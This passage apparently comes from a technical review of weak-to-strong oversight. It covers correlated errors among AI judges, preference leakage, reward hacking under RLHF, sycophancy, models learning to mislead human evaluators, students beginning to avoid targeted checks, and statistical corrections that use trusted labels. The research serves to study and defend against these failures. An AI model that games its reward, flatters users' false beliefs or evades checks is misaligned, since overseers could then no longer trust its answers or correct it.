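A student can also be wrong where its teacher gives little guidance. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, 2026) trained Llama models on two datasets of paired chatbot replies, using four combinations of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They scored each model's confidence in the human-preferred reply on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted any score below 0.5 as a mistake. They call a student's mistake "blind-spot deception" if the student's score is below 0.25 and the teacher's is between 0.25 and 0.75. Between 0.2% and 45.7% of the students' mistakes met this definition, depending on the dataset and training method.

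"Confident error under teacher uncertainty" would be a more accurate name for this measure than "deception", because ordinary overconfidence is enough to meet the definition. The measure does not test whether the student represents the right answer internally, or whether it behaves differently because the teacher is unsure. The teacher's uncertainty is also not a blind spot in the earlier sense, since developers can see it and send those cases for checking.

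The term comes from an earlier paper, *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which examines whether, when two training goals conflict, strong models behave well in areas the weak model knows about and badly in areas it does not. That is closer to deception because the behaviour changes with the overseer's knowledge. Even so, such a difference would not establish that the model intended to mislead anyone.

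Osooli and colleagues suggest using the spread of the student's confidence scores as a warning sign. Across their eight settings, the spread had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the measure, though they describe their correlations as exploratory. The link is partly true by definition, because a student whose scores all lie near 0.5 cannot make a confident mistake. In the setting with the lowest rate, the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.12, so the cutoff of 0.25 was about two standard deviations below 0.5. In the setting with the highest rate, the standard deviation was about 0.30, so the cutoff was less than one standard deviation below 0.5.

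### Mistakes shared across companies

An overseer from another company can still make the same mistakes as the student. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. This rate was only 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, but about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

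Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Recent models also share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two replies was better. Each was 91 to 93% accurate, but pairs of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their mistakes were unrelated. A second judge would therefore miss roughly 60% of the first one's mistakes, instead of about 8%.

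*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that such comparisons can make hard questions look like shared flaws. Suppose two models are always right on the easy half of a test and 80% accurate on the hard half, where their mistakes are unrelated. Each is 90% accurate overall, but they are wrong together on 2% of questions, twice the 1% expected from their overall accuracy. When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and in some cases agreement fell slightly below the expected level.

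However, Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions from the models' own mistakes, so a flaw that all the models share makes the affected questions look hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, those models' errors hardly seemed correlated, and the correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

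An overseer will miss a mistake it shares with the student whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model with different training might avoid a flaw that comes from similar training data, but a question that is hard for every model needs an answer from another source. Hossain and colleagues tried to separate the causes by using a group of weaker models to measure difficulty. Adjusting for difficulty left the correlation between the strong judges almost unchanged on one dataset and reduced it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This is evidence against difficulty as the main cause, though different questions may be hard for strong models than for weak ones.

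Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when the forecasters are unbiased. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. It measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. By this measure, the errors of two perfectly calibrated forecasters who both gave every event a 50% chance would have a correlation of 1. The reported correlations therefore do not show how much of their error the models could have avoided.

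### Judges related to the models they judge

A judge may also reward a familiar style. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs *self-preference*. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges also favour students trained on their outputs. They trained copies of a small model on answers written by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both systems compare the students. Their score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For two evenly matched students, a score of 20% means that each judge prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, while the other judge prefers that student in 40%.

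| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect almost vanished when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It was also much smaller, at 5.2%, when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing them.

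The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove differences in style or format reduced the bias score from 17.5% to between 9 and 10%. Telling the judge to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

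Evidence on self-preference is mixed, partly because a judge may prefer its own family's answers when they are better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every image-and-text model it tested, relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern among its three judges. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how much each judge favored its own family with how much other judges favored that family. One Qwen judge was 2.8 percentage points harsher on Qwen models than the other judges were.

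### Whether a panel helps

Developers often combine several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the average of their votes is only as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. However many judges a panel has, this number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they would almost never have been wrong if their mistakes had been independent. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed,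 explained only 7 to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

On the first dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and 67.5% for the average judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a developer needs correct answers to find the best judge, and one who had to pick blindly on the first dataset would have done better with the panel.

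More elaborate voting rules did not fix the problem. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) rated four AI systems that read company filings, using a standard statistical method and no correct answers. All four were rated highly reliable, but the method would treat any mistake they all made as the true value.

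Adding different kinds of judges can help, but the accuracy of each judge matters too. Hossain and colleagues found that the three strong judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. They combined six strong judges, including these three, with five weaker open-weight models. The mixed panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. On a safety dataset where the strong judges were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

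Developers may be able to choose a better mix of models without correct answers for the task. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured the overlap between 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. Five-model panels chosen for low overlap gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels. When the researchers held overlap fixed, choosing models whose answers differed more in meaning did not reduce shared mistakes.

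## When the overseer's verdict is used as a reward

A student that copies an overseer's labels repeats the overseer's mistakes about as often as they occur in the training data. When developers use the overseer's verdict as a reward instead, the student writes its own answers, the overseer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any kind of answer that the overseer overrates then becomes more common, even if the student rarely produced it at first.

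### Reward models and reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high score, called the reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard version, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

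1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The developers then train the student to earn high scores from the reward model. If an AI judge makes the comparisons instead of people, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

The reward model is trained to copy the overseer, so it inherits the overseer's systematic errors and adds some of its own. In the next stage, the student learns from answers it generates itself, a difference from copying that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. The human simulator described earlier only predicts the overseer's verdict, whereas a rewarded student also chooses what the overseer will see. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, points out that even a reward model that is accurate on average can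 fail, because training can steer the student toward the answers the reward model overrates most.

### The optimum and a worked example

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the student maximises

average reward − *β* × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the student's outputs. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so *r* − *β* log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every output. It follows that

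new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(*r*/*β*)

A smaller *β* means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers are good and get a reward of 1, and 79% are plainly bad and get 0. The other 1% are wrong but persuasive, and the judge gives them 1.5. At a *β* of 1, the formula multiplies the three shares by 2.7, 1 and 4.5, which gives 0.54, 0.79 and 0.045. These add up to 1.38, so the persuasive answers now make up 0.045/1.38, or about 3%.

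| | Good | Plainly bad | Persuasive but wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.22 |
| *β* = 1 | 39% | 57% | 3% | 0.44 |
| *β* = 0.3 | 71% | 10% | 19% | 0.99 |
| *β* = 0.1 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 1.44 |

The average reward keeps rising, but the share of good answers peaks at about 71% and then collapses. If tested on the starting model's answers, the judge would have been right 99% of the time, and a model trained to copy its scores would have misjudged the same 1%.

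The persuasive answers take over only because the judge prefers them to good ones. If the judge merely missed their errors and gave them a reward of 1, there would be one for every 20 good answers at any *β*, so their share could never exceed 4.8%. The extra half point multiplies the ratio of persuasive to good answers by e^(0.5/*β*), which is 1.6 at a *β* of 1 and 148 at a *β* of 0.1.

Selecting answers by score has the same effect without any training. In *best-of-n* sampling, developers generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. In this example, the best of 10 answers is good 81% of the time and persuasive but wrong 10% of the time. With 100 answers, the best is good 37% of the time and persuasive but wrong 63% of the time.

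### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers call this pattern *over-optimisation*, or *reward hacking*. To measure it cheaply, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define the truth. They used its verdicts on up to 90,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, then optimised against those. The true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, it followed the curve

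true gain = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better true scores.

Even errors with no pattern, which a copying student would average out, reduce the gain. A reward model is a fixed function, so it always overrates the same answers, and picking high scores partly means picking those. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

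score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the two variances are equal, only half of an apparent gain is real. But expected quality still rises with the score, as Gao and colleagues note, so errors of this kind cannot explain the fall in quality. Explaining it requires errors like the overrating of persuasive answers, which is concentrated among the highest scores.

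Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far to optimise with a given amount of data. They show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developers allow. *K* should therefore grow only as fast as log *M*. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, the peak gain followed √log *M* closely between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. That is 500 times as much data, but it raises √log *M* by only 40%. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a student.

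Both studies define the verdicts behind the labels as the truth, so the reward models' errors come mostly from their limited data and size. More labels reduce such errors, but not the ones that come from an overseer's blind spot.

A more accurate judge can also produce a worse student. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used AI judges to train story-writing models, and a larger model trained on Reddit votes served as the reference. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the students of the direct judges reached a higher peak score from the reference.

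One reasoning judge, trained to agree with the reference, did so about 83% of the time. Its student's rating, on a scale like the one used in chess, peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a student whose judge had no such training and agreed only 60% of the time was at 542. This does not show that reasoning harms a judge, because the researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods and the reference answered directly. When they used another model as the reference for a small sample, that model picked the direct judges' students in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

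### Different judges, different errors

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama student models against reward models built on the same two families. Both reward models were 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons. The researchers used the average score of two larger reward models as the true score. By the end of training, 41 to 66% of the students' gain in reward had no matching gain in true score. The true score levelled off instead of falling, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

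They then asked the students ordinary factual questions, along with questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist:

| Student | Reward model | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left ordinary questions unanswered | Answered ordinary questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
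| Llama | None | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details, and the students trained with it invented more of them. The Llama model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and its students mostly explained how to look up the answer. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reveal this difference.

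A third error, repeating a user's wrong suggestion, hardly changed in frequency as the students were trained. Both reward models scored answers with this error about the same as answers without it. This matches the worked example, in which an error that the judge overlooks keeps its share of the answers, while one that it prefers comes to dominate them.

The preferred feature can be trivial. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the student kept apologising until training collapsed.

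### Length, hedging and agreement

Reward models have long tended to favour long answers, and attempts to correct this can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each model chose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The padding should not affect the choice. The oldest model picked the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer.

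Student models can respond strongly to a reward model's preference for longer answers. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, one group's answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens during training. Across the four combinations of student and reward model, growth in length was associated with 14 to 30% of the unearned reward, though this estimate is correlational.

All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also penalised expressions of uncertainty. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

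*Sycophancy* is agreement with a user's false belief. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model judged correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training will make a student more sycophantic. If a share *p* of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief, weak optimisation changes that share by about

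*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / *β*

With a reward gap of 0.1 and a *β* of 1, agreement rises by 2.5 percentage points if *p* is 50% but by only 0.1 points if *p* is 1%. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs is therefore fairly safe under weak optimisation, but it may not be under strong optimisation, since the persuasive answers in the worked example also started at 1%.

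Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophancy. For each of many questions, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Best-of-*n* selection increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

### When people are the judges

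Student models rewarded by the overseer's verdict may also become better at persuading people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

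| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. On the story task, evaluators also became more likely to mark a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence.

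In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with this experiment. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could not judge whether an answer was correct. The training code also cut the stories so short that the student could not have answered 86 to 88% of the questions from the text it was given.

With the original flaws in place, they reproduced the rise in reward without a gain in accuracy. After they gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the flaws back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

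Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the approval figures. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They report that the original researchers described the judge's limited information as part of the design. Whether or not it was intended, the reward model had a blind spot that covered nearly every question. The experiment is therefore evidence of what can happen when a judge cannot check the answers, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

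### Penalties

The KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early and did not improve the true score at a given divergence. In the worked example, a *β* of about 0.3 is best, but finding that value requires knowing which answers are good. The penalty protects a student only if the answers in the blind spot are rare at the start and the amount by which the judge overrates them is small compared with *β*.

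Other penalties target a particular error, so developers must already know about it. Fein and colleagues identified the direction in a reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removed it. This reduced length bias, and the same method reduced the model's bias against answers that express doubt. It failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

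Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction for agreement that keeps a student from becoming more sycophantic than its starting model. To apply it, developers need to know which of the user's beliefs are false, and they need a reliable detector of agreement. The student could exploit the detector's errors instead.

Removing one known bias may also leave others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train the student directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and correcting for length did not eliminate it.

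### Reward ensembles

Another remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. Suppose the worked example has three judges and a *β* of 0.1. If only one of them overrates the persuasive answers and the other two give them 0, the average reward for these answers is 0.5 and their share drops to 0.03%. If two overrate them, the average is 1 and the share is 4.8%. If all three do, the share is 88%, the same as with one judge.

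*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, if reward models' errors are unbiased, a student trained on an ensemble of *n* of them falls short of the best possible true reward by an amount that shrinks as 1/√*n*. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

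In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble of models judged a student's solutions to school mathematics problems. The student's accuracy improved at first but later fell, while the ensemble's score kept rising. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that disagreement between judges gives no warning of an error they all share. An ensemble helps with an error only if enough of its members don't make it.

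### Fresh judgments and better judges

A reward model learns from the starting model's answers but must later score very different ones. Developers can therefore collect new comparisons of the student's current answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this on a small student, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation decreased each round, mostly in the first three, but some remained after the fourth. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest.

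This assumes that the overseer judges the new answers correctly. In the experiment that was true by definition, because the larger model's verdicts were the standard. Fresh judgments can correct a reward model that predicts the overseer's verdicts wrongly, but if the overseer itself finds the wrong answers persuasive, each new round of judgments confirms the error.

A more capable judge might have fewer blind spots. Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally trained better students, even when the judge was already larger than the student. With one reasoning judge of fixed size, a 4-billion-parameter student peaked after about 320 training steps and an 8-billion-parameter student after about 130. This suggests that a judge may need to improve along with its student, although each result comes from a single training run.

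*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model with the student's internal activations, which differed when the student was exploiting the reward. The method works only if exploitation leaves a detectable trace, and Wen and colleagues found no useful trace in their program-writing model. A type of detector that was almost perfect at spotting deliberately planted flaws did little better than chance on that model's wrong programs.

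Wang and colleagues checked some answers during training. For each checked answer, they replaced the reward with the true score and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated the answer by too much. They kept the expected penalty constant, so penalties were larger when checks were rarer. Checking 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the student's win rate by about 4 points, while rare checks with large penalties were barely better than no checks.

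Random checks worked as well per check as checks aimed at suspicious answers. The targeted checks applied whenever one reward model's score for an answer exceeded another's by a set, large margin. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below that margin, an early sign that the student was learning to avoid the checks. Such checks can catch an error that every judge shares, which an ensemble cannot, but only if the true score comes from a source that does not share the error.

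## Correcting a biased teacher with a few trusted labels

*Trusted labels* are obtained independently of the teacher and are accurate enough to check it. They are expensive, so developers can often afford only a few hundred. That is too few to train most models, but it can be enough to measure the teacher's average error, because estimating an average takes far less data than learning a function.

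### Estimating the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many teacher labels with a few trusted ones. The teacher labels a large set of inputs and also the small set that has trusted labels. The estimate is

corrected average = average teacher label on the large set − average of (teacher's label − trusted label) on the small set

The second term estimates the teacher's bias, so subtracting it gives the right answer on average, however inaccurate the teacher is. This assumes that both sets are random samples from the same population and that the teacher did not train on either. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula.

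Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers from a student. Experts check another 200 answers, which the judge also scores:

| | Experts approve | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 134 | 26 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 34 |

The judge approves 160 of these answers and the experts approve 140, so the judge is 10 percentage points too generous and the corrected approval rate is 70%. The 95% margin of error is

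1.96 × √(variance of (judge − expert) / 200 + variance of judge / 10,000)

Counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0, the two variances are 0.15 and 0.16, which gives a margin of 5.4 points.

| Source of the estimate | Approval rate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | ±0.8 |
| Experts alone | 70% | ±6.4 |
| Both | 70% | ±5.4 |

Using the AI judge's verdicts alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but the answer is wrong. Adding more verdicts would hardly narrow the margin of the combined estimate, because nearly all of its remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 expert checks. Reaching the same margin with expert checks alone would take about 275 of them, so the 10,000 AI verdicts replace about 75 expert checks.

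If the teacher is poor enough, the combined estimate can have a wider margin than the expert labels alone would give. Developers can prevent this by multiplying the teacher's labels by a weight in both terms. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight. In the example, the best weight is about 0.67, which narrows the margin to 5.1 points.

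Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better than this for yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen answers. They also show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, its verdicts can at most reduce that number to a quarter. In their tests on exam questions, yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge weaker than the model it evaluates therefore cannot replace most of the expert checks.

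High agreement with experts does not guarantee a small bias. A judge that agrees with them 95% of the time can overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, which is enough to reverse a true difference of almost 10 points.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that, with very few trusted labels, the method can do worse than using those labels alone, and it requires at least 15. In its simulations, the corrected tests kept false positives at the intended rate even when the judge had several biases at once.

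### What an average leaves uncorrected

A judge's approval rate can be correct on average but wrong for particular kinds of questions. Suppose the rate is 50 percentage points too high on one kind of question, which makes up a fifth of the total, and accurate on the rest. Subtracting 10 points everywhere corrects the average, but it leaves the rate 40 points too high on those questions and makes it 10 points too low on all the others.

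Developers who know which questions the bias affects can estimate a separate correction for them, using only the trusted labels for that group. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this to many overlapping groups at once. It adjusts the judge's probabilities so that they are right on average within each group, such as long answers or answers from the judge's own model family. The paper proves a limit on the remaining bias in any group whose errors are reflected in the features the method uses to describe answers. In tests, the method also reduced bias in groups nobody had specified. Bias that is not reflected in those features would remain.

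### Correcting the training loss

The same subtraction can correct a student's training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, train a student on preferences between pairs of answers, most of them labelled by an AI judge. Their loss is

corrected loss = loss with AI labels on the large set − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels) on the small set

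On average, this equals the loss that human labels on every example would have given, whatever the student's parameters. In principle, it therefore removes blind spots as well as the average bias. In practice, correcting the labels for one kind of input depends on having trusted labels for similar inputs. A student that learned each kind separately would copy the AI judge on any kind missing from the small trusted set.

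Xia and colleagues warn that just mixing a few human labels into the AI-labelled data does not generally remove the bias, because a student model that learns the average label still inherits most of it.

The answers labelled by humans may also have been generated by a different model than those labelled by AI. Xia and colleagues allow for this by giving more weight to human labels on answers that are more common in the AI-labelled set. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, their students performed almost as well as ones trained entirely on clean labels, though some tests used another model's verdicts instead of human ones. Reweighting cannot help with kinds of answers that are missing from the human-labelled set.

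A correction based on few labels is noisy, so applying all of it can do more harm than good. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply only part of it. With plentiful teacher labels, the best share is

*B*² / (*B*² + *S*/*n*)

where *B* is the size of the teacher's bias in a training step, *n* is the number of trusted labels in that step, and *S*/*n* is the noise that remains after a full correction. If *B*² and *S*/*n* are equal, the best choice is to apply half of the correction. With more trusted labels, the share approaches 1.

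Frankel and colleagues tested this on a reward model, using about 3,900 human-labelled comparisons and roughly 19 times as many labelled by a teacher. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons for four teachers:

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
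| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

In the last two rows, pooling all the labels was worse than ignoring the teacher, but neither correction ever did worse than human labels alone. The bottom row is surprising because that teacher had a randomly initialised output layer and agreed with people no more often than chance, yet using its labels with a partial correction raised accuracy by 5 points. Such labels can hardly have taught the student what people prefer, so some of the advantage of partial correction probably comes from something else, such as steadier training.

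### Fitting the teacher to the student's errors

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, change what the teacher predicts. In ordinary matching, the teacher predicts labels for the student to copy. In their method, it instead learns to predict the student's errors:

1. The student makes a prediction for every labelled input, and subtracting the true label gives its error, or *residual*.
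2. Researchers fit the teacher to these residuals.
3. The fitted teacher estimates the student's errors on the unlabelled inputs.
4. Researchers subtract a fraction of each estimated error from the student's prediction and refit the student to the results.
5. They repeat the cycle until the student stops changing.

Suppose the true value is 10, and the teacher recovers only half of any pattern it is fitted to because its penalty for large parameters is too strong. The teacher's label is then 5, and a student trained to match it learns 5 however much data it has. Now suppose the teacher is instead fitted to the student's errors. A student that starts at 0 has an error of −10, which the teacher estimates as −5. Subtracting the whole estimate moves the student to 5. Its error is now −5, the teacher estimates −2.5, and the student moves to 7.5. Each round halves the remaining error.

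This works only if the teacher recovers at least part of the error. A teacher that can represent only smooth daily curves, for instance, will miss most of an error confined to noon, and the student may keep much of it.

Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the two methods can differ sharply. In the problems they construct, teacher and student both use a flexible form of ridge regression, and the teacher's penalty is fixed. For the least favourable true functions, the matching student's error stays above a positive constant at any sample size, even with the best possible student penalty. With a suitable penalty, the residual student's error shrinks towards zero at the fastest rate any method can guarantee. In one case the proof covers, its mean squared error is proportional to *n*^(−2/3), so 1,000 times as many labels reduce it to a hundredth. In simulations with other models, including small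 neural networks, the matching student's error also levelled off while the residual student's kept falling.

They then tried both methods on photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. The labelled photos were clean, while the unlabelled ones were pixelated or distorted at five levels of severity. The teachers were small neural networks that compressed 40 image features into a layer of 4 or 16 units, and the student was a linear classifier.

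Matching gave a slightly lower loss when the damage was mild, and the residual method did better when it was severe. On pixelated photos, this was true with both teachers. On distorted photos, the residual method's advantage was much larger with the more biased 4-unit teacher. The residual method therefore helps most when the teacher's bias is large, and can slightly increase the loss when there is little to correct.

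This experiment used 70% of about 13,400 photographs for training, so it does not test the method with few trusted labels. The method also needs a teacher that researchers can refit repeatedly, which rules out a finished reanalysis or a commercial AI judge. For those teachers, researchers can instead train a separate model to predict the student's errors.

### A correction for tropical cyclones

Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, trained such a model to correct ECMWF's AIFS forecasts, which make tropical cyclones too weak. The model's inputs are AIFS's forecast of the storm and its surroundings, and forecasters' estimates of the storm's current state. It combines decision trees with a neural network to predict a correction, which it adds to AIFS's wind and pressure forecasts. An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, built the system in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

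The trusted labels were best-track records of storms from 2016 to 2024. On 70 storms from 2025, the correction cut the average error in maximum wind from 28.9 to 10.8 knots and the bias from −28.8 to −1.9. The average error and the bias were almost the same size before the correction, so nearly all of AIFS's error was in one direction.

The third column below shows what would have happened if the researchers had simply added 28.8 knots to every forecast:

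| Wind bias (knots) | AIFS | AIFS + 28.8 | AIFS-TC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All storms | −28.8 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| North Indian Ocean | −10.9 | +17.9 | +0.1 |
| Southern Hemisphere | −24.9 | +3.9 | −9.7 |
| Rapid intensification | −71.1 | −42.3 | −19.5 |

The constant correction removes the average bias by construction, but it makes the North Indian storms far too strong and leaves rapidly strengthening storms far too weak. A correction that depends on the storm does much better in both cases. This correction does worse than the constant in the Southern Hemisphere, where AIFS-TC still underestimates winds by almost 10 knots. FNV3, Google's specialised cyclone model, has a similar bias there of −11.0 knots.

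The largest remaining error is in *rapid intensification*, when a storm's maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots in a day. Allen and colleagues gave these cases double weight in training, but AIFS-TC still forecasts winds 19.5 knots too low. Part of this shortfall arises because the cases include only storms that did strengthen rapidly, so any forecaster who was unsure beforehand will look too cautious. Official US forecasts had a bias of only +0.6 knots across all storms in the North Atlantic and East Pacific, but −19.7 knots during rapid intensification. More training on the same inputs may therefore not remove the whole gap.

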